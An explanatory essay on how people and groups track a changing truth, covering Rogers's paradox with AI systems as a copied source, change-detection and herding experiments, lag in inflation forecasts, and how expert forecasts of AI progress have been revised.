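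Conformists don't necessarily take over a population. *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists* (Kandler and Laland, 2013) finds that strong conformity goes with fewer conformists, though many can persist if they conform only weakly. In the paper's model, much of the population copies even when the environment is very unstable, and greater cultural diversity helps the population adapt.

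### People who learn from AI systems that learn from people

People can copy from a language model that has itself learned from people's writing. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) add such a system to Rogers's model in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*.

Collins and colleagues simulate 1,000 people in an environment that has a 0.01 probability of changing each period, and each change makes everyone's behaviour outdated. People who learn on their own succeed with probability about 0.63, after a penalty for learning this way. People with the right behaviour survive each period with probability 0.93, and those without it with probability 0.85. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.93 gives the baseline of 0.58 that the researchers use as their measure of how well the population understands its environment.

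The AI system updates after every period to match the population's average. If 70 per cent of people have the right behaviour, a person who asks the system has a 70 per cent chance of getting it. Asking carries no penalty. People who do better leave more successors with the same learning habits.

In the long run, the measure stays at 0.58, even if the system becomes easier to learn from than other people or passes on information more reliably than they do. As with the snerdwumps, this is because a system that only reproduces the average adds no new information about the environment, and people use it until it is no better than learning for themselves.

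Collins and colleagues then try several remedies. In one, they make the system unavailable whenever learning alone would be more promising. People then rely on the system much less, but the measure doesn't change. This fits Rogers's argument, since people already stop using a source when they would do better learning on their own.

Letting people override the system helps. They ask it first and, like critical learners, learn for themselves if its answer fails. With the paper's formulas and numbers, the measure rises from 0.58 to roughly 0.89. The benefit is smaller when the environment changes very quickly. But the simulation assumes people can tell whether an answer has worked, and Collins and colleagues cite research in which people accepted wrong answers from AI systems as correct.

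When people can override the system, updating it less often than every period does almost no harm, up to a limit on the time between updates. That limit is shorter when the environment changes faster.

The baseline system never investigates anything, unlike systems that search the web or test their own code. Collins and colleagues therefore also consider one that can learn directly from the environment. If it learns reliably and with little effort, the population does much better, even if nobody checks its answers. If it learns with little effort but often reaches wrong conclusions, it makes the population worse off unless people check.

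They also model loss of skill. Each time a person learns from the system, her chance of succeeding alone falls by 10 per cent, so after five uses it is about 41 per cent lower. This loss makes people who check the system's answers do worse, because they are less able to correct bad ones. If people can also learn from each other, at a higher price but without losing skill, the population gradually shifts towards human teachers and continues to do well. The 10 per cent figure is assumed, not estimated from data.

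In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) extend the model to several sources of different quality. They find that average success can rise if a central system steers each person towards the most promising way to learn. This can help only if the sources differ in quality or cost.

All these results come from simulated people and a simulated AI. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tests part of the argument on real language models, each trained partly on the output of the one before. He distinguishes two ways in which copying loses knowledge. A copy may be inaccurate, or it may be an accurate copy of something that is no longer true. If a share φ of facts comes from fresh sources in each generation, the rest are copied correctly with probability σ, and facts change with probability u, the share that the models know in the long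 run is

φ / [1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)].

With φ = 0.21, σ = 1 and u = 0.05, this is 84 per cent, the same as the share of snerdwumps with up-to-date information. If one copy in ten is inaccurate, it falls to 65 per cent.

In one experiment, Le used 2,000 invented facts that changed at a known rate. Models gave outdated answers more often when the facts changed faster. After measuring how well the models copied facts that didn't change, he could predict the results for less common facts to within 0.03 on average. Models that kept the internal settings of their predecessors retained more facts when nothing changed, but also carried over more outdated ones.

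The experiment confirms that accurate copies go out of date in real language models much as they do in Rogers's model. The paradox comes from how people respond, which the experiment doesn't test but Le addresses in theory. If people can ask a language model instead of finding things out themselves, they do so until its answers are only just reliable enough to justify the effort saved, and somebody still has to do the work of gathering fresh knowledge.

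## Do people in experiments follow a changing truth as the models predict?

The models predict that herds will break up even without news, that actions will switch more often than the state, and that large or conformist groups will be slow to notice a change. Experiments can check these predictions because the researcher sets the state and knows exactly when it changed. Nearly all the models also assume that each person gives the right weight to the chance of a change, and we can test this assumption on people who work alone.

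### One person and two urns

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked people to watch a computer draw balls from a red urn, in which most balls were red. Before each draw, the computer had a chance ε of switching permanently to a blue urn, in which most balls were blue. Each ball was a signal about the current urn, and the signal's accuracy α was the share of balls that matched their urn's colour.

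In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. After every ball, they stated the probability that the switch had already happened. Accuracy was 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, and ε was 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent. Both numbers stayed on the screen, so participants had everything they needed to work out the right answer. After a blue ball, it is

new odds of blue = (old odds + ε) / (1 − ε) × α / (1 − α),

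and after a red ball the last fraction is turned upside down.

The answers were off by 17 percentage points on average. Massey and Wu attribute the errors to what they call *system neglect*: people react mainly to the balls and too little to the numbers that determine how much each ball should change their answer. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can misjudge both ε and α, and their estimates imply the following:

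| What participants were told | What their answers imply |
|---|---|
| ε = 2% | 3.4% |
| ε = 5% | 5.8% |
| ε = 10% | 7.1% |
| ε = 20% | 10% |
| α = 0.6 | 0.67 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.74 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.85 |

Participants treated a tenfold difference in ε as if it were threefold. We would therefore expect them to overreact when the state is stable and the signals are noisy, and to underreact when the state is unstable and the signals are clear.

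The raw answers from the first study only partly match the models' predictions. In the most unstable condition with the clearest signals, a blue ball raised the typical estimate by 12 percentage points, when the correct rise was 23. In the most stable and noisy condition, it raised the estimate by 2 points, when the correct rise was nearly 6. People underreacted in both conditions, by more percentage points in the unstable one but by a smaller proportion of the correct rise.

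Massey and Wu's second study gives cleaner evidence because they chose sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was nearly the same in every condition. For example, the chance of a switch is 41 per cent after three red balls followed by three blue ones if α = 0.6 and ε = 5 per cent, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red if α = 0.8 and ε = 15 per cent. The 32 students tended to overestimate the chance of a switch in stable, noisy conditions and underestimate it in unstable, clear ones. For 29 of them, most comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

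Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, found that people's average performance at detecting change improved with experience across 12 environments, though in some of them it barely improved. How much people learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was.

### How often people change their minds

In Massey and Wu's third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64 per cent of the time, while someone using Bayes' rule would have been right 69 per cent of the time. They also changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than that person would have.

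To compare these changes with changes in the state, we can use the experiment's probabilities to estimate how often the urn and the colour of the balls changed.

| | How often it changes from one ball to the next |
|---|---|
| Urn | about 5% |
| Predictions by Bayes' rule | 11.3% |
| Participants' predictions | 16.1% |
| Colour of the ball | about 36% |

This is the order that Huang derived for diners in a queue, where actions change more often than the state but less often than the signals. Even perfect reasoning would have produced about twice as many changes of prediction as changes of urn. But these participants saw every ball themselves and watched nobody else. The result therefore supports the general point that noisy evidence causes extra switching, but it doesn't show how much people would switch if they learned from each other's choices. The group experiments described below don't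 settle this, because they mostly report how often people were right, not how often they switched.

When participants in Massey and Wu's experiment first predicted blue, the correct probability of a switch averaged only 11 per cent in the most stable and noisy condition and 90 per cent in the most unstable and clear one. Both figures probably exaggerate the bias. With α = 0.9 and ε = 20 per cent, a single blue ball raises the correct probability from a low value to more than 70 per cent, so even a perfect reasoner would rarely make her first blue prediction near 50 per cent. And when 40 per cent of the balls in the red urn are blue, some people may occasionally guess blue without believing that the urn has changed. Such guesses would also add to the number of switches in predictions.

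### When people can see each other's harvests

In *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) had 163 students at the University of California, Davis, plant either wheat or potatoes in each of 60 seasons. The better crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10. Every 15 seasons, participants moved to a new farm, where the computer again chose the better crop at random. They worked in groups of four to seven, and after the first season on each farm they could look up everyone's latest crop and yield.

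Most of the improvement on each farm came between the first and second seasons. This makes sense, because four people choosing at random will plant both crops seven times out of eight, and comparing the yields then usually shows which is better. People improved much more slowly in a similar task in *Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning* (McElreath, Lubell and colleagues, 2005), where they couldn't see their neighbours' yields.

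The 2008 data suggest that most participants compared average yields first and also considered which crop was more popular. In the same paper's evolutionary simulations, this combination does well when the environment is fairly stable, while pure majority copying does badly after a change.

People knew at each new farm that the better crop might have changed, so the experiment shows how quickly a group finds a new answer once it knows to look, but it can't show how long a group would take to notice an unannounced change.

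People also seem to adjust how much they copy according to how fast things change. Toelch, van Delft and colleagues (2009) report in *Decreased environmental variability induces a bias for social information use in humans* that people favour social information more when the environment varies less. In Rogers's model, the share of copiers also rises when the environment varies less.

### Large groups and an unannounced change

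Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) tested the effect of group size with an unannounced change. Their online participants chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds. For the first 40 rounds, one machine paid more on average than the other two. In round 41, one of the two worse machines became the best. Participants saw their own winnings and how many group members had chosen each machine, but not what the others had won. The analysis covers 699 people, of whom 126 played alone and the rest in groups of up to 27.

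The machine that most people were using paid as well as before, so a player could learn that another machine had improved only by trying it or by noticing that others had switched. This resembles the trap that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, in which nobody learns how good an unused option has become.

Toyokawa and colleagues made the task easy, medium or hard by changing how much the machines' average payoffs differed. In the next table, a positive group-size effect means that people in larger groups chose the best machine more often. The effects are regression coefficients, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their units.

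| Task | Group-size effect after the change | Average conformity exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.67 | 1.65 |
| Medium | −0.26 | 3.00 |
| Hard | −0.10 | 2.67 |

The conformity exponent describes how strongly people favour the majority when they copy. With an exponent of 1, they copy each option in proportion to its popularity. With an exponent of 3, an option that is twice as popular as another is eight times as likely to be copied.

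The prediction that larger groups adapt late holds in the medium task but fails in the easy one, where larger groups did better after the change. This fits the theory, because conformity was weakest in the easy task, and in simulations larger groups stay flexible as long as conformity is moderate. If conformity is strong, a group of three abandons an outdated choice more easily than a group of ten, because two people are more likely than six to try something else at the same time and form a majority.

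Even in the medium task, groups only briefly did worse than people who played alone, in rounds 42 to 45. There was then no clear difference until rounds 67 to 70, when groups did better. Before the change, groups had been ahead from round 9 onwards.

Toyokawa and colleagues conclude that herding is most likely in large groups with difficult tasks, but their simulations of the hardest task barely support this. Using the learning rules they had estimated, they found that small groups did better than large ones after the change in 69.5 per cent of runs in the medium task. In the hard task, group size made almost no difference, with large groups doing better in 50.8 per cent of runs. This may be because fewer people followed the majority in the hard task. About 35 per cent of group members there were estimated either to copy nobody systematically or to avoid the majority, compared with about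 20 per cent in the other two tasks. They kept trying unpopular machines, which helps a group find a better one but also leads to more bad choices.

People also relied on each other less than strong herding would require. On average, players gave others' choices a weight of about 0.3 and their own experience the rest. In the simulations, groups converge on a machine almost regardless of its quality only when this weight and the exponent are both high, for example 0.9 and 3.

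There were few large groups. In the easy task, 43 people played in groups of about 12 to 16, so there can have been only three or four. Members of a group influence each other, and one lucky discovery can improve everybody's results. The positive effect in the easy task therefore needs replication.

### A consensus that changes hands

*The experimental evolution of human culture* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2022) followed groups through repeated changes by placing 4,800 online participants in 180 simulated populations. Each population had 40 generations of 40 people. Each person had to say whether a display of 80 dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow, and the right answer flipped every ten generations.

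Some participants saw the dots for a second, which was enough to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. The others, the copiers, saw only answers from earlier generations. A correct answer earned 1 point, and in two of the five conditions copiers could also pay 0.15 points to see the dots. The simulation gave each new participant the role of someone in the previous generation, and people with higher payoffs were more likely to pass theirs on. Copiers avoided the cost of learning, so by the end of a stable period they made up 67 per cent of the population if they saw one earlier answer and about 74 per cent in the other conditions.

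| What copiers could see | Right just after a flip | One generation later | Nine generations after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 29% | 51% | 70% |
| 40 answers from the last generation | 11% | 18% | 90% |
| 120 answers from the last three generations | 11% | 15% | 89% |
| 40 answers, with the option to pay | 19% | 44% | 93% |
| 120 answers, with the option to pay | 21% | 34% | 93% |

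Copiers who saw more answers did better when the state was stable and worse just after it changed, because they were strongly conformist. By the paper's estimates, when 60 per cent of the last generation had answered blue, a typical copier who saw all 40 answers chose blue about 92 per cent of the time. Copiers who saw only one answer followed the majority less consistently, so they were right less often in stable periods but also wrong less often just after a change.

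The comparison with the first row isn't perfect, because participants in that condition were the only ones who didn't know that the right answer could change. That condition also had fewer copiers, which makes a population quicker to respond.

Copiers who saw 40 answers rose from 18 per cent correct to 68 per cent in the second generation after the flip. We can roughly reconstruct how. Just after the flip, about a quarter of the population saw the dots, so only about a third of all answers were right. The next generation of copiers saw mostly wrong answers and usually followed the majority. But by then so many copiers had failed to pass on their role that more than half of the population saw the dots, and about 60 per cent of all answers were right. Copiers in the generation after that saw mostly right answers and followed the majority just as readily.

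Conformity thus delayed the switch and then accelerated it, much like the inertia and rapid swing in the model of Levy and colleagues. But the fresh evidence came mainly from the simulated selection, which replaced copiers with people who could see the dots, and not from copiers who grew suspicious and checked.

Copiers could pay 0.15 points to see the dots, which made them right about 95 per cent of the time. Only 1 to 2 per cent typically paid just after a flip, when the answers they saw still agreed. When they saw 40 answers, the rate peaked at about 15 per cent one generation later, once the answers had become mixed, and then fell. Levy and colleagues predict this pattern. Paying was worthwhile only for someone less than about 80 per cent sure, and a clear majority in the previous generation was right about nine times in ten. It therefore made sense for people who saw a clear majority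 not to check, even though the population would have noticed changes sooner if more people had.

The accuracy figures in the table exclude copiers who paid to check, so the faster recovery in the last two rows probably comes from other people benefiting from those checks.

### Old answers and rising ones

Participants who saw three generations of answers knew how old each set was, but Morgan and colleagues find that they mostly didn't discount the older ones. Answers from three generations earlier had 83 per cent as much influence as those from the latest generation, while answers from two generations earlier had only 20 per cent. These weights are hard to explain if participants were tracking a changing state. Recovery after a flip was slower with three generations of answers than with one.

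The older answers did let people see a trend. Two generations after a flip, about 22 per cent of these copiers went against the overall majority, compared with 4 per cent in stable periods. Morgan and colleagues think these people were adopting an answer that was gaining popularity. *Humans copy rapidly increasing choices in a multiarmed bandit problem* (Toelch, Bruce and colleagues, 2010) had already found that people copy options whose popularity is rising fast. A rising option can signal a change before it has a majority, so copying it partly offsets the conformity.

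About 5 per cent of participants went against the social information more than half the time, whether or not the state had just changed. They were usually wrong in stable periods, but they kept an alternative visible, like the outsiders in the star network of Acemoglu and colleagues.

### Would a herd end without news?

None of these experiments directly tests the prediction that a herd ends without new evidence. The slot-machine players and the farmers got new evidence from their payoffs in every round. The study by Morgan and colleagues comes closer, but its copiers saw at most three earlier generations, so they couldn't tell how long a consensus had lasted.

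A direct test would put people in a queue like the diners' and tell them ε. The experimenter would look for the point at which people in a cascade go back to following their own signals, including in queues where the state has not changed. The queues could be short, because with α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05 no cascade should last for more than three people.

The urn experiments suggest that the maximum length of a cascade might depend much less on how fast the truth changes than the model predicts. With α = 0.6, the model's limit is 16 people if ε is 2 per cent and one person if ε is 20 per cent. If everyone instead used the values implied by the answers in the first urn study, cascades would still end, but the limits would be 8 and 2 people respectively.

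## How quickly does expert opinion follow a moving target?

Massey and Wu knew exactly when the computer had switched urns, so they could calculate how far off their participants were. Few questions outside the laboratory have such a record, but inflation does. Official figures eventually show what it was, and since 1968, a quarterly US survey has recorded what professional forecasters expect. Economists combine the two to measure how far the average forecast lags. Experts' forecasts about artificial intelligence are harder to assess because many concern events that haven't happened yet.

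### A test for an average that moves too little

Suppose forecasters' average forecast of inflation for a given period is 2 per cent, and a quarter later they raise it to 2.5 per cent. If the new average fully reflects the news, the revision shouldn't help predict the remaining error. If inflation instead tends to end up above the new average after upward revisions and below it after downward ones, the average is moving in the right direction but not far enough.

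Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a regression:

outcome − average forecast = a + b × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + noise.

Both forecasts must be for the same period. A slope b of zero means revisions are the right size on average. A positive slope means they are too small, and a negative slope means they are too large.

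Their estimate of the slope b for US inflation over roughly the next year was 1.2, according to Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. When forecasters raise their average forecast by 0.5 points, then, inflation tends to end up 0.6 points above the new average, so they have made slightly less than half of the necessary change. With data up to 2016, Bordalo and colleagues estimate b at 1.41.

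We need a further assumption to turn the slope into a delay. Under *sticky information*, a share s of forecasters keep their old forecast each quarter, while the others take in all the news. This gives

new average = s × old average + (1 − s) × fully informed forecast,

which we can rearrange to

fully informed forecast − new average = s/(1 − s) × (new average − old average).

The slope is therefore s/(1 − s), so a slope of 1.2 implies s = 0.55. This means that 45 per cent of forecasters update in any quarter, and a forecaster goes an average of 2.2 quarters, or six to seven months, between updates. The average forecast reflects 45 per cent of a piece of news in the first quarter, 70 per cent by the second and 91 per cent by the fourth.

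Under *noisy information*, every forecaster updates every quarter but sees the news unclearly. Like the crop growers, each forecaster moves only a share K of the way towards her signal. The slope is (1 − K)/K, so a slope of 1.2 implies K = 0.45. The average forecast behaves exactly as before. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar (2018), in *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve*, explain that both kinds of model predict a lagging average even if each forecaster reasons correctly from what she knows.

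Other data can help separate the two. In the survey that Bordalo and colleagues used, about 5 per cent of forecasters left their inflation forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next, compared with the 55 per cent that sticky information would imply. But a forecaster can change her number without having looked at all of the news. Baley and Turen (2024) find in *Lumpy Forecasts* that professionals change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts, which fits the idea that revising takes effort.

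In a separate paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest telling the models apart by how disagreement among forecasters responds to a surprise. If information is sticky, forecasters should disagree more afterward, because some have taken in the news and others haven't. In the simplest noisy-information model, all forecasters adjust by the same share of the surprise, so it doesn't affect disagreement. Wang finds that sticky expectations perform better than noisy information when a model must also explain forecasters' stated uncertainty.

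The lag also varies. Coibion and colleagues cite evidence that forecasts come closer to full information during downturns, in the US and many other countries. Forecasters seem to follow the economy more closely when it is changing quickly, whereas the participants with the urns hardly adjusted to how unstable the state was.

### Individuals can overreact while their average lags

If a forecaster reasons correctly, her revisions shouldn't predict her errors, however noisy her information is. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with 22 series of forecasts from two surveys, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. They estimated the slope relating errors (the outcome minus the forecast) to revisions. The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 series, so when the average rose, it usually ended up too low. The slope for individuals was negative in 14, so a forecaster who raised her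 forecast usually ended up too high. For the total value of US output, for example, the slope was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

To see how both can be true, suppose every forecaster predicted 2 per cent inflation last quarter and inflation is now heading for 3 per cent. Each forecaster gets a private signal. The signals average 3 per cent, but they are so noisy that each forecaster should move only 40 per cent of the way towards their own. The average forecast then rises to 2.4 per cent.

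Now suppose the forecasters all react 50 per cent too strongly, which is about what Bordalo and colleagues estimate on average. They move 60 per cent of the way to their signals, and the average forecast rises to 2.6 per cent, still 0.4 points too low. But a forecaster whose signal was 5 per cent moves to 3.8, when her signal justified only 3.2, and one whose signal was 1 per cent moves down to 1.4 instead of 1.6. These excesses largely cancel in the average, which is still too low because nobody has reacted to the signals that other people received.

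| | Correct reaction | Reaction 50 per cent too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast after the news | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Slope for the average | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Slope for individuals | 0 | −0.33 |

Overreaction thus makes the average lag less. The average still moves too little as long as forecasters stop short of their own signals.

The pattern is common but not universal. For the inflation measure with the slope of 1.41, the individual slope is 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so noisy information alone would explain that series quite well. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, individuals underreact too. Recording errors could also make individuals seem to overreact, because a forecast recorded too high increases the revision and lowers the measured error. Bordalo and colleagues checked this using revisions to the forecast for a different quarter, and individuals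 still overreacted.

When forecasters have more information in common, the average forecast should lag less, since each person already reacts to much of what the others know. Market prices give everybody the same up-to-date evidence, and Bordalo and colleagues suggest this as a reason why forecasts of long-term interest rates show little or no lag by this test. For the ten-year US government bond, the slope for the average forecast was close to zero in both surveys.

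But the same forecasts were too high by almost half a percentage point on average. Interest rates fell for decades, and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. This error appears in the regression's constant, a, because forecasts were too high whether or not forecasters had just revised them. A group can therefore lag behind a long trend and still pass the slope test.

### Why a lag doesn't prove herding

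We can use the crop growers to check what can be learned from the slope, because we know exactly who watches whom. With ρ = 1, a grower's best forecast of future demand is her estimate of current demand, so we can apply the regression to the average estimate of a very large group. As before, shocks and signal errors both have a variance of 1.

| What the growers use | Error variance of one grower | Slope for the average |
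|---|---|---|
| Own signals and own memory | 0.618 | 0.62 |
| Own signal and others' last estimates | 0.555 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus one remembered number | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The growers in the first row never see anyone else's estimate, and their average still lags behind the target. Watching others increases the slope in the second row and reduces it in the third, although it makes each grower more accurate in both cases. So we can't infer from a positive slope that people copy each other, or from a larger one that they copy more.

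The group with the best-informed members also does not always have the most accurate average. The isolated growers' average has an error variance of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 in the second row. Their individual errors are larger but more independent, so more of them cancel.

Individual forecasts offer a better test of herding. If forecasters deliberately stay close to the consensus, they put too little weight on their own information, and their individual slopes should be positive. Bordalo and colleagues find mostly negative slopes, which stay negative, and often become more so, after controlling for how far each forecaster was from the previous consensus. Herding may still have some effect, but it can't be the main one in these data.

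The opposite motive, a wish to stand out, would produce overreaction. That wish is probably not the whole explanation, because forecasters also overreact in the anonymous survey. Giacomini, Skreta and Turen (2022) tested for herding among about 75 professionals who forecast US inflation between 2007 and 2014, and found no support for it. Baley and Turen, however, include strategic concerns about the consensus in their model of why forecasters revise infrequently.

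Bordalo and colleagues also cite Fuhrer (2019), who found that forecasters above the consensus tend to revise downwards later, and those below it upwards. Copying is one possible explanation, but there are at least two others. Other people's forecasts contain information, so moving towards them can be sensible. And if a forecaster was far from the average because of an unusual signal, her next signal will probably be less unusual, which brings her back towards the average even if she has never looked at the consensus.

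### Questions that change and questions with one answer

Forecasts about AI have a complication that inflation forecasts don't. The organisation METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. Comparing two questions about these measurements illustrates the complication. How long a software task can the best system complete today? In what year will a system first complete eight-hour tasks?

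The first question is about a changing state, because its answer changes whenever somebody releases a better system. An answer that was right last year may be wrong now. The second question has one fixed answer, which nobody knows yet, so experts who move their estimate from 2030 to 2028 have changed their minds about a date that stayed the same.

Questions about AI's dangers also differ in whether their answers change over time. How much harm current systems could do changes with their capabilities and the safeguards around them. Whether AI will ever cause human extinction has one fixed answer, although what people do in the meantime may determine it.

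When an expert forecasts the date of a single event, nobody can calculate her error until the event happens, but we can still look at how she revises her forecast. If she reasons correctly, nobody should be able to predict whether her probability that the event happens by 2040 will rise or fall. That probability is a martingale, like the diners' belief about which restaurant was better on one particular evening. A long series of revisions in the same direction would suggest that each was too small.

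Surveys of experts often report the median date by which they expect an event, and this date can move later just because time passes. Suppose an event has a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year, whatever has happened before. The median wait is then 17 years, so a survey in 2026 would give a median date of 2043. If the event hasn't happened a year later, the median date becomes 2044, even though nobody has changed their mind about how likely it is in any given year. A forecast that moves one year later each year may therefore reflect no new information, and a forecast that moves earlier has moved against this drift.

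### Forecasts of what AI systems can do

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting contests). Some of its questions are about quantities that are measured soon afterwards.

In late 2025, the panel forecast how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

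The error is large, but a reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five problems and the forecast of 14 per cent means about two. When the panel answered, the four best systems had each solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The problems also change over time, so a later score may partly reflect a change in the problems.

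In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of tasks, as measured by METR, that AI systems would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers.

| | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year in which tasks reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
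| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey began, the longest task a model had managed was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only about 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months to go.

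The two columns are also hard to reconcile. The task length would have to double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The experts may have expected a slowdown or given less thought to the more distant question, but we can't tell which from the medians alone.

Panels have underestimated AI before. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions from an earlier tournament on existential risks had resolved. Participants had expected language models to score lower than they did on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. But such errors aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of models raises scores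 on many tests at once. The three underestimates may therefore reflect a single surprise.

Other forecasters have predicted benchmark results more accurately. In a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

None of these results is an error-on-revision test, because they show that a forecast was too low but not whether the forecasters had recently raised it, or by how much. A group that had just raised its forecast a lot could make the same error as a group that hadn't thought about the question for a year.

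For some questions about the present, there is no agreed outcome to compare answers with. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small, but it shows that experts can disagree widely about the current state of AI as well as its future.

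### Surveys about a date

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents give the year by which they think this is 50 per cent likely. Portfolio's Hungarian article on the latest round, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the medians.

| Survey | Median year |
|---|---|
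| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The median wait fell from 45 years to 18. All three revisions went in the same direction, as we would expect if researchers kept revising too little. But this is weak evidence, because three revisions would all agree one time in four even if each were equally likely to go either way.

A change of wording doesn't explain the trend, because the questions in the 2023 survey were almost identical to those in the two earlier rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). But wording matters a great deal within a single round. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. This gap is three times as large as the total change in forecasts since 2016, and the surveyors can't fully explain it.

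The respondents changed as well. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the surveyors removed people they had invited by mistake. The surveyors think the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues. If those researchers expect faster progress, their absence makes the median forecast later, and the survey may understate how far opinion has moved since 2016.

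The results were also slow to reach readers. Researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, 21 months later. After the previous round, in October 2023, the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) appeared within about three months. The median moved five years earlier in the 14 months between those two rounds. If it continued at that rate, it moved another seven or eight years by the time the 2024 results were published. This extrapolates from one interval, and opinion may have stayed the same or reversed direction. But a reader who takes 2042 as researchers' current view is relying on evidence almost two years old, however quickly researchers update.

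The median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. A small change of opinion could have caused much of this jump, because people favour round numbers in such answers. In the pooled 2024 responses, 51 per cent gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. If about two in a hundred respondents had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have been below 10 per cent.

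Combining the surveys into one series would also be a mistake. The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median year of 2050 for AGI in spring 2026, eight years later than the researchers had given in December 2024. But the panel used a different definition and forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, so the later date doesn't show that experts became more sceptical. The 2050 median also applies only if they agree before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent.

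A forecast of what a panel will conclude can differ from a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report on another question after critics pointed out this difference, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### People who answered twice

The panel has a big advantage over the AI Impacts surveys because the same people answer more than once. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, participants rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is one of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

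The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Although these rises were modest, 15 per cent of participants went up by more than one level and 11 per cent went down by more than one. A median would not have shown most of these changes, including those of the people who had become less impressed.

The gap between the two groups also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters may have copied the experts, whose earlier answers the institute had published. Or both groups may have seen the same new systems, which surprised superforecasters more because they had expected less.

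Experts who copy each other heavily should disagree little. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the panel's first surveys, differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. So much disagreement is evidence against heavy copying, but it doesn't rule out weaker copying, and some of it may only mean that people understood the questions differently.

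Small groups of forecasters can move much faster. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" (the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work) from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. His colleague Eli Lifland moved by a similar amount, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They work on the same model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates had moved slightly earlier again, but the model had also changed. Such a revision partly reflects changes in the world and partly changes in method, and readers can't tell from the new date alone how much each contributed.

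### Which data would separate the explanations

Expert opinion on AI may move, or fail to move, for at least four reasons, and the published medians are consistent with any of them. Everybody may have seen the same evidence, each person may be slow to update, people may copy each other, or the question or the people answering it may have changed.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Data that would show it |
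|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | People revise at the same time, even if they can't see each other's forecasts | The exact date of each forecast and a list of what each person had seen |
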